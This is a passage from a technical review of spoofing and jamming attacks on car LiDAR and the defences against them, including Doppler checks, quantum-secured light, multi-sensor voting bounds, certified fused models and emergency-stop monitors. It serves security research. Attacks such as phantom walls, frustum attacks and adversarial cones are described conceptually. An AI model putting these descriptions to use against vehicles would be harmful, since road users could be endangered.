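The proposed remedy is to change the chirp rate at random from scan to scan, so that what the attacker learned no longer applies. When the rate changed by 20 per cent, the false signal spread over many frequencies instead of forming a clear beat, but it still added noise. Even with a 60 per cent change, the signal-to-noise ratio was about a tenth of its value without an attack, and the sensor needed 3.2 times the frequency range to recover its normal precision.

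The secret again protects the sensor only until an attacker copies it. The simulated attacker needed 1.4 microseconds to match a chirp, while a false echo had to arrive within about 1 microsecond. The defence relies on that small difference, which faster components might eliminate. Cost is a more immediate obstacle, and Nonaka and colleagues give it as the reason FMCW LiDAR is little used in cars.

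### Doppler checks and quantum signals

Hu and colleagues propose a check that needs no secret. When a car approaches a stationary object, the Doppler effect raises the frequency of the light once on the way out and again on the way back. Light sent directly from a stationary attacker makes only one trip. For a car moving at speed v towards the source, the shifts are

2v/λ for a true echo and v/λ for a false signal,

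where λ is the wavelength. At 50 kilometres an hour and 905 nanometres, these come to about 31 and 15 megahertz. The check applies to each point separately, so a phantom with a perfect shape and shadow gains nothing from them.

At a red light, both Doppler shifts are zero, so the check can't tell the signals apart. An attacker may also change the frequency of the false light or move. For moving attackers, Hu and colleagues also compare the speed calculated from the Doppler shift with the rate at which the measured distance changes.

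In a small physical test, Hu and colleagues aimed a red laser at a mirror moving at 0.75 and then 1.5 centimetres a second, and measured 0.75 and 1.55. They tested attack detection only in numerical simulations. The measurement would be harder with an ordinary pulsed LiDAR, because a 5-nanosecond pulse unavoidably spans roughly 90 megahertz, several times the frequency difference the sensor has to detect. The method seems better suited to FMCW LiDAR, whose long measurements allow finer frequency resolution. It also requires additional components, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge would raise the price.

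Quantum-secured LiDAR aims to detect attackers who measure the sensor's light and send back a copy. *Quantum secured LiDAR with Gaussian modulated coherent states* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensor that randomly varies two properties of very weak light. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from measuring both properties exactly at the same time, so a copy based on such measurements contains extra noise, which the receiver can detect. Earlier proposals used either entangled photons, which are hard to produce and detect efficiently, or single photons. The single-photon schemes can be insecure because real lasers sometimes emit several photons instead of one.

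In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the check detected more than 99.9 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Each check needed 2 million pulses, which take 10 milliseconds to send at 200 million a second. Repeating it in all 28,900 directions of a VLP-16 scan would take nearly five minutes, though a car might check only a few directions.

A bigger problem is that the simulation assumes the receiver detects one ten-thousandth of the light sent out, and on a road the share is far smaller. The formula that Rezaei and colleagues use gives less than one billionth for a receiver with an opening of 1 square centimetre and an object 60 metres away that reflects a tenth of the light. With half as many pulses, cutting the simulated share by a factor of ten reduced the detection rate from about 91 per cent to less than 5. The principle may be sound, but these results don't show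 that it would work in a car. Even if it did, it would only detect the copied light, not recover the true echo.

### Recovering the echo beneath the attack

A flood of pulses usually hides the true echo without destroying it. The receiver records the full waveform, which is the light's intensity over time. Ordinary signal processing keeps a peak, generally one of the strongest, and discards the rest. During an attack, the strongest peak usually comes from the attacker.

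*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method that searches the discarded data for the true echo. It uses the fact that many LiDARs measure in several directions at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so every receiver records the same false pulses at the same moments, while the true echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances.

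Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to label each part of a waveform as background, true echo or attack. Their system deletes the parts labelled as attack and takes the highest remaining peak as the true echo. When at least four lasers measured at once, it placed 82 to 90 per cent of the points within half a metre of their true positions. A simpler method, subtracting the average of the waveforms, recovered at most 46 per cent of the points in simulated attacks.

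The comparison between lasers is essential. In simulated attacks using nuScenes data, the detector CenterPoint scored 58.7 out of 100 when five lasers measured together, but 0.2 when only one laser measured at a time. It scored 72.7 without an attack.

For the physical tests, the researchers and a LiDAR manufacturer built a sensor that outputs full waveforms and measures in 96 directions at once. They collected 700 scans and labelled 3,106 vehicles by hand. PULSAR-Net had trained only on simulated attacks, yet it recovered 92 per cent of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73 per cent while driving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. Dual-domain fingerprinting also scored 73 per cent, but that figure counts individual measurements, not whole vehicles. PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, fast enough for a LiDAR that produces ten scans a second.

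More than a quarter of the hidden vehicles in the driving tests remained missing. Yoshida and colleagues did not analyse how often the system created false objects while driving, and had no attack-free scans of the same drives for comparison. The method relies on an attacker being unable to send different pulses to different receivers. The researchers argue that doing so would require several beams no more than a millimetre wide, all aimed at a moving sensor from perhaps 100 metres away. This seems a reasonable limit for a roadside attacker today, although such an attack isn't physically impossible.

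PULSAR-Net is an empirical defence for now, and because it is a trained model, it may have adversarial examples of its own. An attacker who knows the network could look for pulse patterns that it labels as true echoes, or that make it delete the true ones. The training data included pulse patterns with random timing and strength, but none designed to fool this network.

| Method | Recognises false light | Recovers a masked echo | Most realistic test |
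|---|---|---|---|
| Timing randomisation | No, but prevents precise placement | No | Commercial sensors |
| Silent shots | Yes, if the attacker keeps transmitting | No | Medical drop counter, where the check failed |
| Interval fingerprinting | Often; fails against dense floods and relays | If the sensor finds the true pair | Commercial sensors |
| Dual-domain fingerprinting | Often; relays remain | 73% of measurements | Prototype indoors, with the check applied afterwards |
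| FMCW with random chirps | Yes, unless the attacker copies the chirp in time | Yes, with less precision | Simulation |
| Doppler check | Yes, if the car is moving | No | Slow mirror on a laboratory bench |
| Quantum-secured light | Yes, if the attacker measures and resends | No | Simulation |
| Waveform reconstruction | Often | 73% of hidden vehicles while driving | Prototype on a moving car |

### When the light is genuine

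Even perfect authentication of the returning light would not guarantee an accurate picture of the road. The adversarial shape that Tu and colleagues place on a car's roof reflects the sensor's own pulses, and the detector misinterprets the resulting points. A mirrored sheet on the road deflects the pulses away from the sensor, so there is no false signal to reject, and the missing echo looks the same as one lost to a puddle.

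An angled mirror, like those in Yahia and colleagues' tests, can create a phantom using only the sensor's own light. The two pulses return with the correct interval and ratio of strengths. In an FMCW LiDAR, the light has the correct chirp, and because it has made a full round trip, its Doppler shift matches that of a stationary object at the phantom's position. Nobody has measured and resent the light, so a quantum check finds no extra noise. The sensor measures the length of the light's path correctly, even though the lane ahead may be empty.

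## Guarantees from several sensors at once

An angled mirror can give a LiDAR a flawless echo from a van that isn't in the lane, but a radar or camera might show that the lane is empty. Extra sensors add information to the reading S(w, a). This is one way to avoid the proof about two scenes with the same reading, as long as the attacker can't falsify the new information too. How many sensors a car needs depends on how many the attacker can corrupt and what each can establish alone.

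### Counting sensors

In an ideal case, every sensor can answer the same question by itself, such as whether a pedestrian is standing in the lane, and its answer is always correct unless an attacker has corrupted the sensor. The attacker can corrupt any s sensors and make them report anything.

With s + 1 sensors, the car can detect every attack that changes an answer. At least one sensor is intact, so if all of them agree, their answer is right. If they disagree, the disagreement shows that a sensor has been corrupted, but not which one. With 2s + 1 sensors, the car can also find the right answer by majority vote, because at least s + 1 sensors are intact. With only 2s sensors, the attacker can force a tie.

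Real sensors don't respond to every difference between scenes, so the guarantee depends on how many sensors can distinguish the scenes in question. Take two scenes with no safe output in common, and let D be the number of sensors whose readings would differ between them without an attack. The car can always tell the scenes apart if D is at least 2s + 1, where s is the largest number of sensors the attacker can control. If D is 2s or less, the attacker can split those D sensors into two groups of at most s. In the first scene, the attacker makes one group report its readings from the second scene. In the second scene, the attacker makes the other group report its readings from the first. The two scenes then produce identical readings, so no software can be safe in both.

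Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, derive the same limits from the theory of error-correcting codes, treating each sensor as one symbol of a message. In their example, two states of a system produce the same reading on one of five sensors and different readings on the other four. An attacker who corrupts two sensors can then produce readings that have two possible explanations. Either the system is in the first state and sensors 4 and 5 are corrupted, or it is in the second state and sensors 2 and 3 are corrupted.

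### Readings over time

One reading may not settle a question that a series of readings can. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, study a system that changes by a known linear rule:

x(t + 1) = Fx(t) and y(t) = Hx(t) + e(t).

Here x is the system's state, such as the distance and speed of a van, and y lists the readings of all the sensors. F describes how the state changes, and H describes what each sensor measures. The attack e is zero for intact sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. The attacker corrupts at most s sensors and does not switch to others over time.

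Fawzi and colleagues proved that the state can be recovered exactly if and only if any two different states produce series of readings that differ on more than 2s sensors. This is the condition on D, applied to whole series. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, give an equivalent condition that is easier to apply: the system must remain observable after losing any 2s sensors, meaning that the remaining readings, taken over time, determine the state. So no method works once the attacker controls half the sensors.

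Suppose a car approaches a van at constant speed. Its LiDAR and camera each measure the distance, and a simple radar measures only the closing speed. Two distance readings a tenth of a second apart also give the speed, so the LiDAR or the camera alone can provide both distance and speed. The radar alone can't, because it doesn't measure distance. With s = 1, the condition must hold after any two sensors are removed, and it fails if the LiDAR and the camera are removed. These three sensors therefore can't correct an attack on even one of them. They could if the radar also measured distance, as car radars do.

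Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost every linear system with p sensors can correct attacks on the largest possible number of them, just under p/2. But the exceptions include systems in which a sensor measures only one component of the state, as the simple radar does, and engineers often build such systems.

When there are many sensors, finding the corrupted ones can take a lot of computation, because the obvious method checks every subset. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) identifies a class of systems for which a much faster method exists. Speed hardly matters with three kinds of sensor, because there are only eight subsets to check.

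The theorem's assumptions are a bigger problem for a car. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the observability condition to nonlinear systems, but it still requires a known rule of motion, and nobody has one for a pedestrian who may step off the kerb. The original theorem also assumes exact readings. When readings are noisy, sensors can disagree without an attack. Mishra and colleagues solve this by searching for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent with a Kalman filter over a long enough period. Their method achieves the best possible accuracy, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has less than a second to collect those readings before it reaches a pedestrian 12 metres away.

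### A camera, a LiDAR and a radar

A car can correct an attack on any one of its three kinds of sensor only if each kind can detect the pedestrian on its own. That is plausible at short range in daylight but doubtful at night. Cameras perform poorly in low light, and radar has a lower resolution than cameras or LiDAR, according to Khan, Islam and Hasan's 2026 review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception (also called *SoK*, for "systematization of knowledge"). A LiDAR supplies its own light, but a small one gets only about ten points from an adult 40 metres away.

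Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian in dark clothes beyond the reach of the headlights. D, the number of sensors that respond to the pedestrian, falls from three to two. The car can then detect an attack on the LiDAR or the radar, but can't determine which sensor is right. If the radar also fails to separate the pedestrian from a nearby parked car, D is one, and an attack on the LiDAR goes undetected. A thermal camera would raise D again. Whether the guarantee holds depends on the scene with the smallest D in the operating domain.

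Adding sensors of the same kind helps less than one might expect from their number, because many of a robotaxi's sensors face different ways and don't all see the same object. A shape that misleads the detector behind one LiDAR will also probably mislead the detector behind another. Under the theorem, sensors that a single attack can corrupt together count as one.

### One attack on two sensors

An attacker can fool two kinds of sensor with a single object. A mirror reflects visible light as well as infrared, so the camera may record a reflected van in the same place as the LiDAR's phantom. In 2021, Cao and colleagues presented MSF-ADV, a method of shaping a solid object so that the camera and LiDAR networks both fail to detect it. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

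A year later, Hallyburton and colleagues showed that an attacker can also defeat a comparison between two sensors by corrupting only one. A camera image gives an object's direction accurately but its distance only roughly. If a real car is 40 metres ahead, an attacker can inject LiDAR points 15 metres ahead along the same line of sight. The fake car will pass if the system checks only that the camera shows a car in that direction. The method is called a frustum attack, after the wedge of space covered by a patch of the image.

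Later research extended both ideas. The 2026 *SoK* found that few studies had attacked fused systems, but it cites work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that disturb camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attacker who projects an infrared picture for the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. They inserted phantom cars and pedestrians 20 to 40 metres ahead in 400 KITTI scenes, and the detector reported 88 per cent of the phantom cars and 83 per cent of the phantom pedestrians.

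Those rates are weak evidence of how well a camera protects a car. The detector was built on PointPillars, which in its standard form uses only LiDAR points, so the false pictures may have contributed little. The simulation also assumed that the projection works. On a real road, the attacker would have to estimate how the car's camera and LiDAR are aligned, hit both within tens of milliseconds of each other and keep adjusting the aim as the car moved, perhaps in bright sunlight.

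The timing problem does not arise for an object that stays on the road. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026, *AdvMTO*) altered the colours of a simulated traffic cone, and for some detectors also its shape, so that the detectors would miss it as a car approached. Two of the three detectors they attacked combine camera images with the current LiDAR scan and nine or ten earlier ones. Earlier scans can help against a laser that has just switched on, but here they contain the same misleading cone. To exploit this, the researchers calculated what the LiDAR would have recorded from each of the car's earlier positions. The attack suppressed detection of the cone by all three detectors, but it required full access to each network and a separate cone for each.

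*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the detectors' final boxes and confidence scores. A language model repeatedly edited a text description, such as a person "with a bag in hand", and a generator turned each version into a three-dimensional figure. The search favoured figures that both a camera detector and a camera–LiDAR detector missed from four angles, while keeping their shape close to a real pedestrian's. The paper reports high success rates against both detectors on nuScenes recordings. Like the cone, the figures existed only in simulation, and manufactured copies might work less well.

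Many fused detectors mix the sensors' data inside one network instead of counting votes, so one corrupted input can dominate the result. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fused system was very sensitive to attacks on the camera and much less sensitive to the radar attacks tried. The paper proposes estimating each sensor's reliability and switching away from a suspect one, but does not test this design. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a detector with clean camera images was about as easy to fool through its LiDAR as detectors without cameras. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), training a fused model to resist attacks on one input can make it more vulnerable to attacks on the others.

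### Certificates for fused models

Two methods from 2024 certify fused models. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker can change a limited number of elements in each input, by any amount. Its driving test uses a camera image and a LiDAR depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. The model labels each camera pixel as free road or not.

Like PointGuard, MMCert takes a vote among random samples, but it draws pixels separately from each of the two images. It uses 100 samples and holds a vote on the label of each pixel. Let ρ be the probability that a sample contains no altered pixel. By the same worst-case reasoning as for PointGuard, the label is certain to survive if

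p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − ρ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two labels' shares of the vote. If the attacker alters r₁ camera pixels and r₂ depth pixels, and each sample contains k₁ and k₂ of the n pixels in the two images, then

ρ ≈ (1 − k₁/n)^r₁ · (1 − k₂/n)^r₂.

With the paper's settings of 9,000 camera pixels and 1,000 depth pixels per sample, the guarantee covers at most 31 altered pixels in each image, even when the vote is unanimous. The real limit is lower because the vote is estimated from only 100 samples. An adult 40 metres away in a KITTI image is about 30 pixels tall and 9 wide, so the guarantee covers changes to at most about a tenth of that area.

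MMCert can protect one sensor more at the expense of another by sampling fewer pixels from the one that is easier to attack. If the attacker does not alter the camera image, the guarantee holds for up to 322 altered depth pixels with the same settings. But a laser or radio attack can falsify thousands of LiDAR points. If the attacker controls the whole depth image, ρ is zero unless the samples contain no depth pixels at all, which means driving without the LiDAR. A simple vote among three separate detectors works better when one sensor is lost completely.

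Wang and colleagues give their clearest figures for a different task, recognising emotions from video and sound. MMCert guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40 per cent of the test clips with 8 altered frames in each input, but for none with 10. An older method, which draws its samples from both inputs as a single pool, guaranteed none with 8.

COMMIT, the method that Huang and colleagues used to certify SECOND, covers turns and shifts of the car ahead, which change the camera image and the point cloud together. COMMIT adds random noise to both, with a separate strength for each, and uses the median of the detector's outputs. It tests closely spaced positions of the car and then has to account for the positions in between. Let Mₓ and Mₚ be the largest changes in the image and the point cloud between any position and the nearest tested one, and σₓ and σₚ the strengths of the noise. The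 median output at any position is then at least as high as the lowest value, among the tested positions, of the quantile

q = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)).

If each change is half as large as its noise, q is 0.24. So if a detector's confidence exceeds 0.8 in at least 76 per cent of noisy trials at every tested position, its median confidence will be above 0.8 everywhere in the range.

Huang and colleagues report that fused detectors reached certified detection in 100 per cent of cases when the car ahead turned. The fused detectors also certified sufficient overlap with the true box in 53.23 per cent of cases, in a setting where the single-sensor detectors certified none. Using a second sensor therefore brings a measurable gain, but the guarantee still doesn't cover false points or a projected picture.

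Later work has done more to extend the theory than to apply it to driving. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers attacks that both make gradual changes to an image and replace words in a text. No published certificate appears to cover a driving system that fuses several sensors when an attacker completely controls one of them.

### A sensor that a laser does not reach

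Cars also use LiDAR to work out their own position, by matching each scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) disrupts this with a false wall that moves between 1 and 50 metres from the sensor in a five-second cycle. The wall moves about 98 centimetres per scan, just under the 1-metre limit beyond which the matching software would discard its points. In simulation, the moving wall caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2 per cent of trials, compared with 22.8 per cent for a stationary wall. The attack succeeded nearly every time in physical tests indoors.

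Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR's result with inertial sensors, which measure the car's acceleration and rotation without receiving any signal from the road. It calculates

Δ = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂,

where E₁ is the disagreement about direction, E₂ the disagreement about speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. When Δ exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the LiDAR's position and estimates its movement from the inertial sensors. After the attack, it restarts the matching. In simulation, 96 per cent of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97 per cent of the errors caused by spoofing. The physical tests covered only the attack.

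Two sensors are normally too few to show which one is wrong. They are enough here because a roadside laser can corrupt only the LiDAR. Any sensor that the attack is certain not to affect can resolve a disagreement by itself, if it measures what the other sensors disagree about. Inertial sensors measure only the car's own movement, so they can't confirm or rule out a pedestrian.

Inertial estimates also become less accurate with time. Nagata and colleagues cite 0.29 metres as an error that could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. If the inertial estimate drifted by 1 per cent of the distance travelled, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would reach that error in about two seconds. An attacker might also stay below the threshold. If the system tolerated a speed error of 0.1 metres a second, a steady attack could shift the position by 0.29 metres in about three seconds. Nagata and colleagues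 did not test such an adaptive attack, and acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route.

### Phantoms against missed pedestrians

For obstacles, where no sensor is beyond the attacker's reach, the car has to fall back on a vote. Suppose it reports an obstacle when at least m of its n sensors detect one. To create a phantom, an attacker has to corrupt m sensors. To hide a pedestrian whom all n sensors would detect, the attacker has to leave fewer than m detections, which means corrupting n − m + 1 sensors. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so any change in m that makes one attack harder makes the other easier. With three sensors, the choices are:

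| Detections required (m) | Corrupted sensors needed for a phantom | Corrupted sensors needed to hide a pedestrian | The same, if the camera can't see the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With a majority vote among three working sensors, an attacker who corrupts one sensor can neither hide a pedestrian nor make the car detect one who isn't there. If the camera fails in the dark, corrupting one of the other two sensors is enough to hide a pedestrian. A car that requires all three sensors to detect the pedestrian would then miss them even without an attack.

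In general, if up to b sensors may be blind to a pedestrian, protection in both directions takes

n ≥ 2s + b + 1.

If one sensor is blind and another is corrupted, the car needs four kinds of sensor. If a single object can corrupt both the camera and the LiDAR, the number of corrupted sensors, s, is 2, and the car needs six kinds, all able to detect a pedestrian at the same range. Even a car with a thermal camera has only four, because ultrasonic sensors work only at short range and so don't count.

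A car can use different values of m for different actions. It could slow down gently after one detection and brake hard only after two. An attacker would then have to corrupt two sensors to cause an emergency stop and, in daylight, all three to prevent the car from slowing for a pedestrian. But anyone who can corrupt one sensor can slow down every car that passes.

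## Stopping safely when the sensors cannot be trusted

When its sensors disagree, a car can slow down without working out which one is right, provided that slowing down is safe in every scene that could have produced the readings. Machine-learning researchers study a simpler version of this idea, in which a classifier may abstain, or decline to answer. For a car, abstaining means ending the trip and stopping. That protects people only if the car notices the problem in time and the stop itself does no harm.

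### Classifiers that may decline to answer

An attacker who finds one input that an ordinary classifier gets wrong can cause the same error repeatedly by resubmitting it. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that a classifier can prevent this by abstaining, even if the attacker's inputs look nothing like the training data.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then takes a batch of unlabelled test inputs, any of which may come from an attacker, and searches for a rival classifier that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. The training data doesn't determine which of the two is right, so Rejectron gives no answer wherever they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. The perfectly correct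 classifier is one of the possible rivals, so Rejectron gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the batch.

With n training inputs and n test inputs, ε also limits the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron turns away. Except with a small probability δ, both shares are at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If d is 10 and n is 1 million, ε is about 2 per cent. A neural network might have a VC dimension of 1 million or more, and reaching an ε of 1 per cent would then take about 800 billion training inputs and as many test inputs.

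A car also can't wait for a batch, because a million scans take 28 hours to collect at ten scans a second. The guarantee also allows errors to be consecutive, so an attacker could cause 20,000 wrong answers in a row, lasting half an hour. Most seriously, the proof assumes that each input has one correct label that never changes. A real van and a perfect phantom produce the same scan, so under this assumption "van" is the right answer to both.

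Later work does without the batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, let the inputs arrive one at a time and count two kinds of failure: wrong answers, and abstentions on ordinary inputs. Abstaining on an attacker's input costs nothing. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the bounds. If the program knows how ordinary inputs are distributed, it makes at most

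d · ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3)

errors on T inputs, with an average of no more than two needless abstentions. For d = 10 and a million inputs, that is about 480 errors. If the program doesn't know the distribution, it can reduce its errors only by abstaining more often, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that no method escapes this trade-off.

Even 480 errors in 28 hours would be far too many if each could be a missed pedestrian. The method must also learn the correct answer at least whenever it makes a prediction, but a car that wrongly predicts an empty lane may not learn of its error until it hits someone.

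*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to a whole sequence of actions. Its program imitates an expert, compares each planned action with those of alternative policies that fit the training data equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. The paper's example is a car trained on dry, sunny roads that pulls over in a blizzard. To prepare for new conditions, the program needs recordings of the expert in those conditions, which for a car would include drives under attack. The guarantee also covers only what happens up to the stop, so it leaves out a crash in which a lorry hits the car after it has stopped in a fast lane.

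### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as seeing through it

Noticing that something is wrong seems easier than working out what is really there. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, shows that the difference is smaller than it looks. Take a classifier with an alarm, which labels an ordinary input correctly. If an attacker changes the input by up to ε, it either still gives the right label or raises the alarm. From it, one can build a classifier that always answers, and answers correctly after any change of up to ε/2:

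1. Run the classifier with the alarm, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it raises the alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that doesn't set it off, and use the label of that input.

The search always succeeds, because the original input lies within ε/2 and doesn't set off the alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is right. A similar construction turns a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 into one that detects changes of ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can detect about twice as many errors as they can correct, and the same ratio applies to corrupted sensors.

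The search would take far too long to be practical for a neural network, so the theorem is more useful for testing other people's claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Carlini and Wagner had already studied ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and found that many failed even against attackers who knew nothing about them.

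The theorem works with any measure of distance, including the number of falsified laser shots. If a check caught every attack on up to 200 shots, there would therefore also be a classifier, though possibly a very slow one, that stayed correct with up to 100 shots falsified. That is a reason to distrust strong claims for checks that look only at the scan. The theorem applies less strongly to pulse fingerprinting, which uses a secret that the attacker can't freely change.

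A car has an advantage over a classifier because several manoeuvres may be safe at once. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved that for classification, detecting attacks is equivalent to giving correct answers despite them. They also found a task with many acceptable outputs where this equivalence fails, because a defender can produce a correct output but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, can't detect the attack. A slow car can likewise be safe without detecting an attack, though their task is unrelated to driving.

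### What a minimal-risk manoeuvre requires

European rules require an automated car that can no longer drive itself safely to begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which ends when the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for starting one, including unreliable sensor information. Their list mentions malicious attacks only as a cause of failures in the traffic management system. They stress that stopping is the least risky option in the circumstances, but not necessarily safe.

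*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the surroundings doesn't qualify as a minimal-risk manoeuvre. This requirement is hard to meet during an attack, because the car can no longer trust the sensors it needs to check that the hard shoulder is free.

A car that can no longer trust its sensors could use its last trusted scan to avoid kerbs and parked cars while it stops, but that scan is not good enough for avoiding people, who may have moved since. A hard stop from 60 kilometres an hour takes 2.4 seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 3.3 metres, roughly the width of a lane.

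### An independent monitor

A simple program that runs beside the main driving software can trigger a stop when that software misses something. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) wrote *Perception Simplex* in response to fatal crashes. In all four crashes for which they found public investigation reports, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

Their monitor uses Depth Clustering, the geometric algorithm with a proven minimum height for the obstacles it detects. Apollo drives the car, and the monitor compares Apollo's list of objects with the obstacles that Depth Clustering finds. If Apollo has missed one that the car could hit, the monitor brakes. Under the proof's conditions, the car never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height as long as its speed stays below

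v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is the deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping. With the values in the simulation, this limit was 17.71 metres a second, or 64 kilometres an hour. The researchers then deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output. Below the limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment.

They also tested Depth Clustering on recordings of 16 scenes from Waymo's dataset, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object, and in the other 10 the algorithm had split a vehicle into two boxes.

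The monitor should work well against an object like Tu and colleagues' rooftop cargo, which confuses a neural network but still reflects the laser. The proof assumes the echoes are real, so it doesn't cover spoofing, which Bansal and colleagues explicitly exclude. The monitor and the driving software use the same LiDAR, so a laser that erases a pedestrian's points hides the pedestrian from both.

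The monitor also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car. A plain wall of false points didn't fool Apollo's network in Cao and colleagues' tests, but it did stop Sato and colleagues' vehicle, which relied on a geometric algorithm.

### Safety controllers under attack

Ordinary cars already have simple systems that brake in an emergency. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested two of them in simulation. Automatic emergency braking activated when the estimated time to a collision fell below 1.2 seconds. Adaptive cruise control kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead.

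The researchers ran each of six driving scenarios 120 times without an attack and reported no collisions. They then inserted errors typical of LiDAR attacks into the list of objects that the controllers received.

| Error | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead vanishes for more than 0.4 s | Highway | Collision in 27.3% of runs |
| Vehicle ahead vanishes | Stop-and-go traffic | Gap of less than 1 m in 34.6% of runs, against 2.3% normally |
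| Phantom obstacle | Highway | Emergency braking in 41.8% of runs |
| Distance overestimated by 20% | Highway | Braking 0.5 s late on average |
| Object flickers from scan to scan | All | Repeated braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs |

The controllers worked as intended, but their designers had expected errors to be rare, brief and unrelated, and an attacker can make them last. When the hidden vehicle reappeared, the emergency brake treated it as new and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. Hiding a vehicle for 0.4 seconds is realistic for an attacker, since Sato and colleagues' laser hid a pedestrian from a fast-moving car for about 2.4 seconds.

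Requiring an obstacle to appear in three successive scans before braking reduced false emergency stops by 63.7 per cent. Slowing down whenever detections became unstable cut highway collisions from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of runs, but made trips 6.8 per cent longer.

An adaptive attacker could get around the three-scan rule by keeping a phantom in place for longer. The rule may even make removal attacks easier, because hiding a real car in every third scan would stop the brake from ever acting, unless the tracker filled in the missing detections.

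The percentages depend on which errors the researchers chose to insert, and don't measure how often a real attack would cause those errors. It is also unclear why the emergency brake acted in 6.1 per cent of the normal runs, since it should act at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and the time reportedly never fell below 1.6.

### The price of half a second

At 60 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 20 metres. It covers the same distance in 1.2 seconds at full speed, so an emergency brake that triggers 1.2 seconds before impact has almost no margin. Each half second spent confirming an attack before braking adds 8.3 metres to the stopping distance.

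Suppose a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead when the first suspicious scan arrives. The last column uses Bansal and colleagues' formula.

| Time spent confirming | Stopping distance from 60 km/h | Speed on reaching the pedestrian | Highest speed that allows a stop within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 m | Stops just short | 60 km/h |
| 0.1 s (one more scan) | 21.5 m | 17 km/h | 58 km/h |
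| 0.3 s | 24.8 m | 30 km/h | 53 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 28.2 m | 39 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 1 s | 36.5 m | 55 km/h | 40 km/h |

If the car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, during a half-second check, it stops in 24.4 metres instead of the 28.2 it would need if it held its speed until the check finished. If the alarm turns out to be false, the car has lost only about 5 kilometres an hour. Checks inside the sensor also have an advantage over checks that compare successive scans, because a sensor can reject false light within a single measurement.

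### When doubt becomes the attack

If a car stops whenever it distrusts its sensors, an attacker can stop it just by making the sensor data look unreliable. This is much easier than creating a convincing phantom obstacle. Published consistency checks also raise so many false alarms that a car that stopped at every one would hardly move, even without an attacker.

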